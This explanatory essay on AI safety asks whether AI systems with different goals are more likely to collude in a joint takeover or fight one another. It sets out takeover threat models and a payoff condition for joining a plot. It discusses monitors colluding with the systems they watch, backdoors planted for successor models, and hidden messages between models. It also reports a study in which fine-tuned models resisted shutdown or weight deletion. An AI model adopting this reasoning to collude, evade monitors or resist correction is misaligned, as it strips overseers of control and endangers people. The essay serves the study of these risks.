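# Do AI systems with different goals trade the risk of a joint takeover for the risk of war among themselves?

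## The claim, and what it means for AI systems to be similar or different

One worry in AI safety is how many capable AI systems might behave when they run side by side. If they share goals, they may find it easy to act together against people. If their goals differ, joint action becomes harder, but they may threaten, arm against and fight one another, harming people in the process.

Forethought's essay *The value of moral diversity* discusses much the same trade-off among powerful people: when those in charge have different values, they can make deals that each side considers a gain, but conflict is also more likely.

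In this debate, a goal is an outcome that a system's choices work towards, whether or not the system has feelings. A goal is misaligned when it departs from what the system's developers and users intended. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) says that a language model's objectives come from training on text, further training by reward, the instructions in its prompt and its stored memories, and that no person fully controls or observes that mixture. In a joint takeover, AI systems act together to take lasting control from humanity. A misaligned goal need not lead to a takeover, since the system may be too weak or its goal may not require interfering with people.

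In some takeover scenarios, a single AI is so far ahead that no rival can check it. It needs no allies and has no equals to fight. The trade-off arises only among several systems of comparable strength, and it is hard to say when there are several, because one model can run as many copies. In Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures*, a fictional company trains one model, deploys many copies of it, and loses control to them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that one to five companies might each run one to three top models in a million copies, which he counted as "basically 10 minds".

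His count assumes that copies of a model want the same thing. If they don't, a million copies could be as many as a million sides instead of one. It is therefore more useful to count goal-blocs, which are sets of AI systems with similar enough goals to act as one side. A similar population has one goal-bloc and a mixed population has several. A goal-bloc in open rivalry with another is a faction.

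### Hubinger's argument and Shah's objections

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued that the first advanced AI systems would probably be similar, and that this would make damaging fights among them unlikely. He expected similarity mostly for economic reasons. Training an advanced system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first one can run many copies, and most other organisations will find it cheaper to license a copy than to train a rival. A state that insists on having its own system will probably imitate the method that already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use the first system to help build the next, so later systems will probably inherit its alignment, whether good or bad.

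He concluded that the deployed systems would be either all aligned to about the same degree or all misaligned. He expected them to cooperate easily, since they would share most of their structure and perhaps nearly all their weights (the numbers set during training). He also thought bargaining failures, in which parties who could have struck a deal end up in a costly fight, would be rare. When critics pressed him on this last claim, he argued that the dangerous negotiation is between an AI that serves people and one that does not, and that the two never exist at the same time in a population of similar systems. He added that misaligned systems could all wait and defect together, so that no failed early attempt would warn anyone, which his critics disputed.

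Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raised two objections. The first was that calling systems "similar" means little without specifying in what respect. He expected AI systems to share algorithms but differ in the data used for fine-tuning (extra training that fits a general model to a task), and he thought that alignment depends heavily on fine-tuning. The second was that Hubinger's reasoning would also apply to humans, who are structurally very similar to one another and still fail to coordinate and reach bargains. Shah wrote that even identical systems could come into conflict if each one's preferences refer to itself.

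Hubinger answered that AI systems would be much more alike than humans are. That helps his case only if the systems also share goals, because humans share structure without sharing goals. He thought AI systems would share goals, arguing that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning only points it at a task and leaves its underlying goals in place. So the disagreement is an empirical one about how far modest further training can make the goals of copies of one model diverge.

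### Similar in what

Shah's demand has at least four answers, and two systems can match on any one of them while differing on the others.

AI systems can share weights and training. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) treats a common base model as a major risk factor for unwanted cooperation, because agents built on it are more likely to settle on the same Schelling point, the option each expects the others to pick without discussion. Yet shared weights do not guarantee shared goals. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of one model, one prompted to book its user a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. Both might accept any flight, or they might fight hard for their own itinerary. It is hard to tell in advance which they would do.

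AI systems that share a goal may still fail to cooperate. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, fine-tuned two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the rules for making way for emergency vehicles. One copy learned the American convention of pulling over to the right and the other the Indian convention of pulling to the left. When the two shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. The sample is small and the test deliberately awkward, but it is a clear case of models failing to coordinate despite sharing an origin and a purpose.

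AI systems that are built differently, including models from different companies, could still share goals and so form a goal-bloc. Variety in goals may protect people less than it seems to, though. *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a thousand AIs that all pursue slightly different strange ends. None of them has a reason to keep people around, so their number doesn't protect anyone. Hector Zenil and colleagues are more hopeful in *Agentic Neurodivergence as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025). They argue that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible and propose a mix of differently aligned systems, in which competition keeps any one from dominating and some team up with whichever agents are closest to human interests. On both views,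 variety protects people only if at least some of the systems care about them, but the two disagree about whether anyone can count on that.

AI systems can share a bargaining rule, the standard by which a system decides which division of gains it will accept. Suppose two systems must divide the capacity of a data centre, and one side paid 70% of the cost. One system divides in proportion to contribution and asks for 70% of the capacity, while the other divides equally and asks for 50%, so their claims add up to 120%. They can deadlock even though both want only computing power and may prefer either split to leaving the data centre idle. A system that foresees the deadlock may try to commit to its demand first, so that the other has to adapt. When both try this, they enter a commitment race. One participant in the 2020 exchange thought that systems of similar design would tend to start with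 similar notions of fairness, but that later tuning to represent different clients could make those notions diverge.

Finally, they can serve the same people. Copies of one model may serve different people, as when one negotiates faithfully for a buyer and another for a seller. Hammond and colleagues stress that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* applies the same lesson to developers, who could build separate but compatible systems or a single joint one. Hubinger granted that AI systems aligned with different people would still have to bargain. He expected this to go better than bargaining among misaligned systems, because he thought humans were less inclined than a misaligned AI to carry out extreme threats.

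Systems that serve different parties can also have the same goal. For example, two systems that work for rival companies could share a misaligned goal that neither company knows about. They would look like competitors but belong to the same goal-bloc.

### Two copies and one server

A self-regarding goal is one that refers to its holder. Take two exact copies of a model, A and B, and a server with room for only one of them. If both have the goal "this server works through the queue of medical scans", A can hand the server to B without any loss to its goal. If both have the goal "I run on this server", A's best outcome is B's worst. The copies have the same weights and their goals are worded the same way, but "I" refers to a different system in each. Hammond and colleagues call the objectives in the first case identical and those in the second merely symmetric, as when two contestants want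 the same prize.

The goal need not be selfish or sinister. Arbel and colleagues describe a copy of Claude, Anthropic's language model, whose goal is that all copies together help users, stay honest and improve the lives of farm animals. It could safely share control of money and computing power with its copies. Another, whose goal is to do these good things itself, would keep control to itself, because its copies would each try to take the resources for their own good works.

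The makers of an AI system partly decide which kind of goal it has. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that designers have to specify where one agent ends and the next begins. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tried to move that boundary by training. They fine-tuned five versions of each of five openly available models. They trained each version on 1,200 short dialogues that stated what "I" refers to: the weight file, the running process, the model family, the objective, or the preferences. The dialogues expressed no wishes or intentions.

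They then told the models about another deployment with the same weights, context, objective and preferences. Before the special training, fewer than 1% of answers called that deployment "me". Afterwards the share was 80% for versions that identified with their objective, 70% for those that identified with their weights, and zero for those that identified with the running process. The researchers also proposed to shut each model down and give its work to the identical deployment. The objective versions approved 95% of the time, the process versions 11%, and the models without the special training 47%. This last group approved replacement by an unrelated system slightly more often (58%), so they did not favor their own copies.

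These results also bear on Shah's first objection. Five versions of one model, separated only by a small amount of fine-tuning, protected different things. For instance, the versions that identified with their weights refused a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the untouched models did. However, the models chose among labelled options in invented situations, another language model identified their choices, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. No scenario had two copies competing for the same thing. Hubinger could also reply that he was writing about future systems with more settled goals. Still, the findings are evidence against assuming that copies will regard one another as a single self by default.

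### The prisoner's dilemma

Rivals with self-regarding goals can do badly even when both would gain from restraint. Game theorists illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, two AI systems, A and B, share a pool of servers. Each can keep to its share or grab more, and neither sees the other's choice in time to react. The numbers are illustrative and show how well each system does by its own goal, with A's result first.

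| | B keeps to its share | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to its share** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A grabs** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by grabbing and 3 by holding back. If B grabs, A gets 1 by grabbing and 0 by holding back. Grabbing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both grab and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

Copies may have a reason to hold back. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument, made by some decision theorists, that an agent should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent because it can expect the opponent to make the same choice. With the table's payoffs, if B chooses as A does with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 3*p* from holding back and *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*, from grabbing. Holding back is better when *p* is above 5/7, about 71%. Other decision theorists reject this argument.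 They say that A's choice does not cause B's and that, whatever B has chosen, A still does better by grabbing.

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave when they play games with copies of themselves. If advanced systems expect similar decision-makers to choose as they do, that could keep peace among copies whose goals conflict, but it could also help them cooperate against people.

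### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AI systems by two features: whether the systems' goals are the same, overlapping or completely opposed, and whether people want the systems to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite a common goal, as with the two driving models. Conflict is a failure to cooperate between systems whose goals only partly overlap. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, and the textbook case is firms that keep prices high together. Where people want cooperation but the goals are completely opposed, Hammond and colleagues list no failure, because one side can gain only what the other loses.

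In these terms, a joint takeover is collusion on the largest scale, and war between factions is conflict. Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome that could be improved for one party without making another worse off, so it covers an overfished lake and the 1, 1 corner of the table as well as a war. The danger from AI factions is the narrower case of costly fighting, threats or arming that leaves all the parties worse off than some agreement they could have reached. Collusion often means a secret deal between parties with competing interests, but Hammond and colleagues extend it to systems that have the same goal and are jointly misaligned, as in a single misaligned goal-bloc.

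They expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse as systems become more capable, because these failures come from the systems' objectives. Miscoordination inside a misaligned goal-bloc would help the people facing it, but that help is likely to fade as the systems improve.

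## How shared goals make joint action against people easier

A joint takeover needs many AI systems to take part, or at least to keep quiet. A system invited to join can accept, or it can stay loyal to the people it works for and perhaps tell them about the plan.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, has analysed how a single system would decide whether to seize power. In his analysis, the system compares its best permitted option with its best rogue option. The value of going rogue depends on how likely the system is to succeed, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it must do along the way, and how much it minds failing. His example is an employee who considers stealing $10 million from her company. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but she would have to live on the run, and she may like her job and dislike lying.

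Joining a group adds the question of how much of the prize each member gets. A simple condition covers this case. The system joins if

*p* × *s* × *V* − (1 − *p*) × *L* > *B*

Here *p* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, *s* is the system's share of the prize, *V* is what the whole prize is worth to it, *L* is what it loses if the attempt fails, and *B* is what it gets by staying loyal or informing. A dislike of lying or hacking has the same effect as a higher *B*.

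Suppose *V* is 100, *L* is 20 and *B* is 10. Then *p* must be above 30 ÷ (100*s* + 20) for a system to join. If all the plotters share one goal, *s* is 1 and a system joins when the chance of success is above 25%. If five equally strong blocs with different goals would split the prize, each needs a chance above 75%. With twenty blocs, each share is worth only 5, which is less than the 10 a bloc gets by staying loyal, so none joins even if success is certain. This assumes that half the prize is worth half as much. A system that needs only one data centre would care much less about sharing.

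### What shared goals change

AI systems that all want the same outcome don't have to divide it, because each values it in full however many of them there are. Carlsmith notes that deals between systems with different values will often leave each with less. Even exact copies have something to divide if each wants something for itself, such as power. Carlsmith compares copies that each want power for themselves to clones of a psychopathic egoist.

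Shared goals also remove the fear of being cheated by an ally. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith imagines that a model called GPT-6 could hide a backdoor in some code, which a later model, GPT-8, could use to escape human control. If GPT-6 is confident that GPT-8 will have the same goals, it can plant the backdoor and ask for nothing in return. If their goals differ, it has to trust GPT-8, which may not exist yet, to return the favour. If GPT-6 thinks there is only an even chance of that, its *p* falls by half. Systems with different goals might still find ways to make such a deal.

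In this story GPT-6 never escapes. Its developers may retire it, and its goals are still met if GPT-8 succeeds. This lowers *L*, because a member that people catch and delete loses little by its own standards as long as the others can carry on. But shared goals can also raise *L*. If people catch one copy plotting, they have good reason to suspect all the others and may shut them all down. After a failed attempt, the bloc could lose one member or all of them, depending on how people respond.

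AI systems that share a goal also have less reason to report each other's plots against people. A rival that reports a plot gains people's trust and gets rid of a competitor, but a system that shares the plotters' goal would ruin that goal's best chance by reporting them.

*B* may be low for any misaligned system, whatever goals other AI systems have. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* guessed that such a system would value its best harmless option at very close to zero, because its values would barely overlap with people's. If *B* is zero in the example above, one bloc needs a 17% chance of success, each of five blocs needs 50%, and each of twenty needs 80%. Having to share still discourages plotting, but it no longer rules it out. Carlsmith is more hopeful that people can raise *B* by making the permitted option more attractive to the AI.

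He also points out that systems can ignore the cost of failure when a takeover is very likely to succeed. The condition then becomes *s* × *V* > *B*. If people have little to offer, even a small share is enough to meet it, so differences in goals deter an attempt much less once the AI systems together are far stronger than humanity.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that AI systems can collude without being programmed to. If two systems can achieve their goals more easily by working together at people's expense, it is rational for them to do so. The paper treats copies and improved versions of one system as a particularly important case, because they are likely to collude if they are built to have the same goals. However, copies may not share the same goals, since Hao and Ho found that a little fine-tuning can change what a copy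 regards as itself.

Systems with the same goals still need a way to act together. They have to know that the others are willing and when to move, and people can watch the messages they exchange. But some joint action needs hardly any communication. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that people assign to watch another AI for attempts to gain power. The monitor may not be able to do much harm alone, but it can approve behaviour that it recognises as dangerous. If the two systems share a goal and can predict each other, they may not need to exchange any messages. A monitor from another company, trained by notably different methods, is more likely to still be aligned when the first system isn't.

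### Keeping a plot secret

A plot also gets harder to hide as more independent parties learn of it. Suppose each goal-bloc in on the plan independently has a 0.1 chance of informing people. The plan stays secret only if none of them does, so with *n* blocs the chance of secrecy is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. Suppose also that a secret plot succeeds half the time and an exposed one always fails. The last column below gives the chance of success each bloc would need before joining, using the earlier values of *V*, *L* and *B*.

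| Goal-blocs in the plot | Chance that it stays secret | Chance that it succeeds | Chance of success needed to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.06 | none is high enough |

Only the single bloc goes ahead with the plot. The risk of exposure alone would stop twenty blocs, even if they did not have to divide anything.

The calculation assumes the blocs decide independently. They might not, because systems with different goals can still have similar training and reasoning. If all of them always made the same choice, the chance of secrecy would stay at 0.90 for any number of blocs. But a bloc that expects another to inform has a reason to do it first, which would lower the chance of secrecy. The plotters could also approach only a few of the blocs, as long as the rest didn't notice.

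The figure for a single bloc depends on its members all behaving the same way. If a million copies each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of revealing the plan, the plan would stay secret only about 37% of the time. So a very large bloc can keep a secret only if its copies almost never make independent mistakes. An informer helps only if people believe it, and rival AI systems have a motive to accuse one another falsely.

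### Waiting for the best moment

A takeover attempt that people could easily stop today may succeed in a few years, once AI systems are more capable and control more resources. But a system that waits may lose its chance. The essay *Can the AI afford to wait?* points out that further training may change the system's goal, or its developers may replace it with a better model. The system has to weigh how fast these risks build up against how fast its chance of success is growing.

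Suppose a system has a 5% chance of success if it acts now and a 50% chance if it acts in two years, but there is a 95% chance that its developers will have replaced it by then. If its successor will want something else, waiting gives its goal a 2.5% chance, so it does better to act now. If the successor will want the same thing, waiting gives its goal a 50% chance.

How soon AI systems have to act depends on how similar their goals are to those of the next generation. A million copies of a model may share a goal and still have to act quickly, because the next model will have a different one.

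A system would not normally act on a 5% chance. With the earlier numbers, the attempt is worth −14, compared with 10 for staying loyal. It makes sense only for a system with little to lose, such as one whose developers are about to delete it. One commenter on the essay suggested that even such a system could trade with people, seek legal rights, or write arguments for its goals that would outlast it. Each of these options raises *B*. The system might also learn to protect its goal from training, and if it could do this before it was able to attempt a takeover, training would give it no reason to rush. The essay expresses doubt that goals survive training by default but leaves the question open.

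Rivals can create the same urgency. In one argument on the EA Forum, an online discussion site for the effective altruism movement, many misaligned AI systems are in a battle royale, a fight that only one can win. The argument assumes that each system wants to remake the whole world for its own goal. A system that waits until time *t* has a chance *P*(*t*) of defeating humanity, and then the same chance as every other system of winning the war that follows. If there are *N*(*t*) systems by then, its overall chance of winning is *P*(*t*) ÷ *N*(*t*).

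Suppose *P* starts at 1% and doubles every year while the number of systems grows by half. The overall chance rises to 1.3% after one year and 1.8% after two, so the system waits until *P* grows more slowly. If *P* instead grows by half each year while the number of systems doubles, the overall chance drops to 0.75% after one year, so the system should attack at once, although it will almost certainly fail. A system that improves more slowly has more reason to attack early, so the weakest systems would be the first to try.

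On this argument, even successive versions of one product can be enemies if an update slightly changes the goal. People would see a stream of doomed attacks, and AI systems would sabotage and inform on one another. A system might arrange for a competitor to carry out an attack that kills hundreds or thousands of people, so that frightened governments slow the arrival of new rivals. The conclusion depends on the assumption that goals are all-or-nothing, because a system that would accept part of the world has less reason to gamble on a 1% chance of success.

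### Whether people would get a warning

Hubinger used similar reasoning to predict that misaligned systems would wait and then defect together without warning. He thought a deceptive system would act too early only if it feared losing its chance, either because another deceptive system might act first or because its replacement would have different values. Systems with shared goals would have neither reason to act early.

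Shah replied with five ways people might be warned. He thought similarity would make only one of them less likely, unless the AI systems' collective abilities jumped suddenly.

| How the warning comes about | Shah: does similarity make it less likely? | Hubinger's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A weak AI does something bad, which makes it clear that stronger ones built the same way would deceive people | No | Unsure, but he would not call this a warning about deception |
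| A misaligned AI tries a deceptive plan, bungles it and gets caught | No | Yes, because a coordinated attempt is harder to bungle |
| A capable misaligned AI is about to be replaced and tries a plan that will probably fail | No | Yes, because its replacement will probably have similar goals |
| A person shows convincingly that an AI is misaligned | No | Agreed, but he would not call this a warning either, since no harm has occurred |
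| Another AI shows it | Yes | He did not dispute this |

In the case of an AI that faces replacement, the two disagreed about whether misaligned goals would be alike. Hubinger expected them to be. His original argument pointed to copying and inheritance, and he also thought that developers who keep the same basic training process would tend to get the same simple substitutes for the goal they intended. Carlsmith takes a position in between. He expects GPT-6's values to be much closer to GPT-8's than to a given human's, but also thinks different training could make AI motivations diverge more than human values do.

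Shah thought that a group of AI systems would not go straight from barely being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a perfect takeover. Another participant compared them to a crew planning a mutiny. The sailors learn to keep quiet and judge their chances first, so the captain may hear nothing until the crew is strong enough to win, even though its strength has grown steadily. Shah accepted this for attempts to take over the world, but he expected people to catch smaller deceptions along the way. Assuming that abilities grow without sudden jumps and that nobody has solved the problem in time, his personal guesses for the chance of a warning were 90% for offences such as embezzlement, 60% for major damage and 20% for a failed takeover.

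Hubinger and Shah also meant different things by a warning. Hubinger wanted a deployed system to have caused obvious harm in the real world, while Shah counted anything that could persuade experts, including a laboratory discovery. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, falls between the two definitions. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and the harm was real, but the agents were undergoing an evaluation.

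Early failures help only if people have time to respond to them. Carlsmith notes that when AI systems go rogue separately over a long period, people have more time to catch and correct one case before the next. A battle royale might not give them that time. Shah's 20% excludes any takeover attempt that other AI systems thwart, because he thought that people would already have lost meaningful control by then.

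## Whether AI systems with different goals would ally against people anyway

In the earlier examples, differences in goals deterred plotters partly because staying loyal was worth a tenth of the whole prize. If the prize is far larger than anything people can offer for loyalty, blocs with different goals may join a plot almost as readily as blocs with the same goal. Their differences would then do little to protect people from a joint takeover, and the blocs could still fight one another afterwards.

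Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect something like an alliance against people. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page accompanying their book, they imagine a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. The sociopaths start out in factions that fight each other, which suits the children. The children also use a chest of treasure to reward any sociopath who reports a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares think the children would probably lose power once the sociopaths could just take the chest.

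The joining condition shows how weak the children's position may be. Suppose people can pay each system 1 for its loyalty, and the whole prize is worth 1,000. Five allies split it equally, so each share is worth 200. If failure costs them nothing, a system joins when

200 × *p* > 1

People can therefore offer an AI system more than it would expect to gain from the plot only if the plot's chance of success is under 0.5%. That limit rises with the number of allies, but only to 2% with twenty and 10% with a hundred.

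If the plot needs all five systems, people can do a little better by promising the entire budget of 5 to the first informer, which raises the limit to 2.5%. But the bidding may get harder if people use misaligned systems to work out how to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that reliably serves humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that success would permanently leave the misaligned systems with very little, so they expect the systems to search hardest for ways to collude just before the work is finished.

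The bidding example assumes that the allies trust one another to split the prize, that all five are strong enough to claim an equal share, and that a system values 200 two hundred times as much as 1. If any of these assumptions is wrong, people's chances are much better.

### Whether the allies could trust one another

Allies with different goals have a reason to cheat each other after a takeover. If a bloc thinks there is only a 10% chance that the others will leave it a share, the expected value of that share falls from 200 to 20. People can then offer the bloc more than it would expect to gain from joining any plot with less than a 5% chance of success.

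Thane Ruthenis's *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023) describes several ways superintelligent systems might get round this problem. One is that good reasoners tend to reach the same answers, so such systems would come to reason alike wherever they started. Each could then predict the others by examining its own reasoning. A system that decided to conspire and share the gains honestly could expect the rest to do the same, without communicating. Ruthenis compares them to two criminals who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi when questioned separately. People would be like a third man, whom the two barely know, who gives himself away by telling a different story.

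This argument extends the one about similar opponents in the prisoner's dilemma to systems with different origins, and it faces the same objection that one system's choice does not cause another's. Equally good reasoners in different positions may also choose differently. For example, a bloc that expects to win a later war has less reason to share than one that expects to lose it.

Allied AI systems might also merge. In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008), who writes about decision theory and AI, compared the two options for companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep everyone in the larger firm working for its owners. Dai suggested that merging might suit AI systems much better than companies, because two AIs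 could create a third to pursue both their goals.

Suppose two equally strong blocs want different things from resources worth 100, and a war would destroy a fifth of them. Each bloc has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so fighting is worth 40 to each on average. A successor that spends half the resources on each goal is worth 50 to each. Once they have handed everything over to it, neither has the means to cheat.

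Dai returned to the idea in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live comfortably among far more capable machines, as retired people do in a foreign country, if the machines kept peace among themselves with the same laws that protect people's property. Dai objected that systems able to merge would not need such laws. He also thought that an AI that lets people switch it off or alter it could not merge with one that doesn't, which would put safe systems at a disadvantage against systems that can combine.

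Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that laws would protect people even if AI systems obeyed them. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* points out that nobody considers a man a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his own barn. AI systems could likewise respect one another's property and ignore ours. They could also secure agreements by inspecting each other's minds, redesigning themselves to be verifiably trustworthy, or jointly overseeing the building of a third AI. People could not join such agreements because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a deceptive one. Ruthenis adds that an AI could teach people to tell the difference, but it would then have to share the gains with one more party.

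Present AI systems could not make these deals, because they cannot reliably read one another's goals from their weights. Ruthenis also accepts that the allies could not build a successor while people could still stop them. They would have to overthrow people first, expecting to merge later, and each might then try to rig the new AI in its own favor. He replies that people sometimes keep treaties, so superintelligent systems surely could, and that cryptography might let them approve the successor only if it has the promised values. If the ability to verify promises improves gradually, AI systems may for a time be powerful enough to plot but not yet able to trust one another.

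### Drexler's demand for an argument

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people have assumed that AI systems would collude without showing it. In his essay "Applying superintelligence without collusion" (2022), he disputes the view that several superintelligent systems "would inevitably collude and act as one". In a later exchange, he wrote that dismissing promising approaches "calls for something like a theorem". The claim he rejects covers every possible arrangement of such systems, so one workable arrangement without collusion would refute it.

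Eric Drexler envisions AI systems that answer questions. Some propose plans, others look for faults in them, and people choose. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which restates a section of his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, lists conditions that help or hinder collusion and argues that developers have ordinary reasons to prefer the ones that hinder it.

| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Why developers might want the second anyway |
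|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Competing proposals give better answers |
| A partial plot is enough | One defector ruins the plot | Varied critics catch bad answers |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Proposers and critics have opposed jobs |
| Free communication | Few, narrow channels | Fewer unwanted dependencies |
| Repeated dealings and visible actions | One-off decisions that others can't see | A fixed model gives stable results |
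| Shared knowledge of the situation | No shared knowledge | Each system gets only what its task requires |

Repeated dealings matter because they let partners reward good faith and punish betrayal. A reader's reply to Ruthenis gives an example of how an AI service might avoid them. A system spends a fraction of a second checking the next five minutes of treatment for a patient in intensive care. Milliseconds later, with no memory of the patient, it checks whether a building will stand. It has no information about who sent the request or whether anyone is watching, and no spare time to think about its allies.

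Only one row of the table concerns goals. Most of the protection comes from isolation, short memory and the number of independent checks, which could also hinder systems that share a goal. Drexler's case therefore better supports the claim that people can prevent collusion than the claim that different goals will prevent it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think such schemes mainly become too complicated for anyone to see where they will fail. They ask whether the monitors would be clever enough to spot every trick but not clever enough to betray people themselves. They also point out that current models can already pass each other secret messages, even when developers trained them separately. Ruthenis worries that if a monitor is rewarded for reporting hidden messages, the first one it decodes may be a convincing argument for changing sides.

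Drexler doesn't claim that his conditions hold everywhere. An AI agent that keeps its memory, talks freely to other agents and works on long projects meets most of the conditions in the left-hand column. He would use the constrained systems to plan and test physical defences before anyone builds something more dangerous. He writes that stronger systems could then ["plan whatever they want, but with limited effect"]. In the bidding example, the defences would lower *p* for every later plot. The plan works only if the defences arrive first and developers keep accepting the restrictions until then.

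### Whether people could find allies of their own

Ruthenis thinks his exotic arguments are probably right but aren't needed to show that AI systems would ally against people. Oligarchs who hate and fear each other still exploit the same population, and rival senior executives unite against outsiders. He thinks this is because the powerful can negotiate with each other much faster than with the weak, which gives them more chances to protect their interests, so the eventual deal favors them.

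His main example is a member of a pre-industrial tribe whose land attracts two industrial nations. The nations hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe. The tribesman offers to lead one of them to the resources it wants and its rival into a trap, in return for protection. The offer is good and asks little of the nation, which considers it seriously. But before the next meeting with him, its diplomats meet their rivals many times and hint that the tribe dislikes the rivals, to gain an advantage in some unrelated quarrel. The rivals grow suspicious, which makes the trap harder to set and the offer less valuable. Soon both nations know about the scheme, and the rivals make a counter-offer that the tribesman could never match.

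In the bidding example, people made one offer and the plotters had one prize to split. Ruthenis's story adds many rounds of bargaining that people cannot follow. He imagines someone offering an AI two extra paperclips for good work, while another AI offers it a star system for help with a cover-up.

The reader who disputed Ruthenis's use of history said that colonial powers mostly raced and fought each other, with very little cooperation, and that various tribes took sides. The tribes' choices seem to have mattered, since by the reader's account the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. But when Ruthenis asked how often colonised peoples ended up better off, the reader agreed that they generally had not. Likewise, AI systems with different goals may fail to form an alliance, fight each other, and still dispossess people.

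The same reader thought Ruthenis had ignored the best argument against an alliance, which is that misaligned systems that each want power for themselves are also misaligned with one another. Partly aligned systems have in common that they care about people to some extent, and humanity gives them an obvious point to gather around. The misaligned systems could form a counter-coalition, but only out of necessity. The reader compared the two sides with the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War, and predicted that a victorious Axis would soon have fought among itself. The wartime comparison is imperfect, because the Soviet Union fought on the Allied side without sharing the other Allies' democratic values. Ruthenis conceded that he had not answered the strongest version of the argument, but said many people hold the version he attacked.

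Partial alignment can keep a system out of an alliance against people when payment cannot. In the bidding example, a system that values people's survival at more than 200 would refuse to join a plot that kills them, even if success were certain. The other allies could offer to spare people, though, and might lose little by doing so. A system that wants people to survive but doesn't mind who is in charge could accept that offer, so its partial alignment protects people's lives better than their control over the future.

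If AI systems can inspect one another's goals well enough to form a misaligned alliance, systems that care about people could use the same ability to find each other and keep impostors out. This requires that some such systems exist. If Hubinger is right that similar systems will be all aligned or all misaligned, a misaligned population would contain none. A mixed population might contain some, but people would then depend on that faction winning a contest against the misaligned one.

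Unequal power among the AI systems would also help people find allies. Suppose one of the five is strong enough to claim 96% of the prize and the others expect 1% each. Each weak system's share is then worth 10, instead of 200 under an equal split, so people can make it a better offer as long as the plot's chance of success is below 10%. The weak systems would also have more to fear from the strong one after a takeover. But their refusal to join wouldn't stop the strong system if it could win alone.

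People's own power matters too. The tribesman had something to sell because he knew the territory. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would have anything comparable to offer, and think that superhuman minds would see us as little more than statues. They compare human rule over such minds to a city whose laws give mice the big decisions and most of the property. The humans in that city would predictably end up in charge, even if nobody could say when.

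The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more hopeful. He uses a simple model to argue that, under surprisingly weak conditions, even a greedy superintelligence would not take everything. One restraint he considers is competition between rulers, which limits what each can take from people who can move to a rival. This gives people some protection even from selfish rulers, but only if they can leave and they produce something the rulers want. An alliance of rulers could agree to stop them from leaving.

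### How much a small share is worth

The bidding example works differently for a system whose goals need few resources. Suppose it wants to run one data centre, and people's payment of 1 gives it 95% of everything it could want. It then joins a plot only if the chance of success is above 95%. The number of allies doesn't affect this threshold, because a fifth of the prize satisfies it as fully as the whole. For the same reason, it is the easiest ally to recruit if people pay it nothing.

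In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the proposal is to train AI systems to have preferences of this kind. The system would value wealth *w*, in dollars, at

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*<sup>−α*w*</sup>

where α sets how quickly extra money loses its appeal. However large *w* gets, *u* never exceeds 1. Let *p* be the chance that a rebellion succeeds and *q* the chance that people pay what they promised. Rebellion is worth at most *p*, and a promised payment of *x* dollars is worth *q* × *u*(*x*). People can make loyalty the better option only if *q* is greater than *p*, and they then have to offer more than

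−ln(1 − *p*/*q*) ÷ α

With α at 0.01, *p* at 50% and *q* at 51%, the required payment is about $394. If the system is 90% sure of getting paid, $81 is enough. Forethought compares this with an AI that values each extra unit of resources equally, which would demand more than half the universe to give up a 50% chance of all of it.

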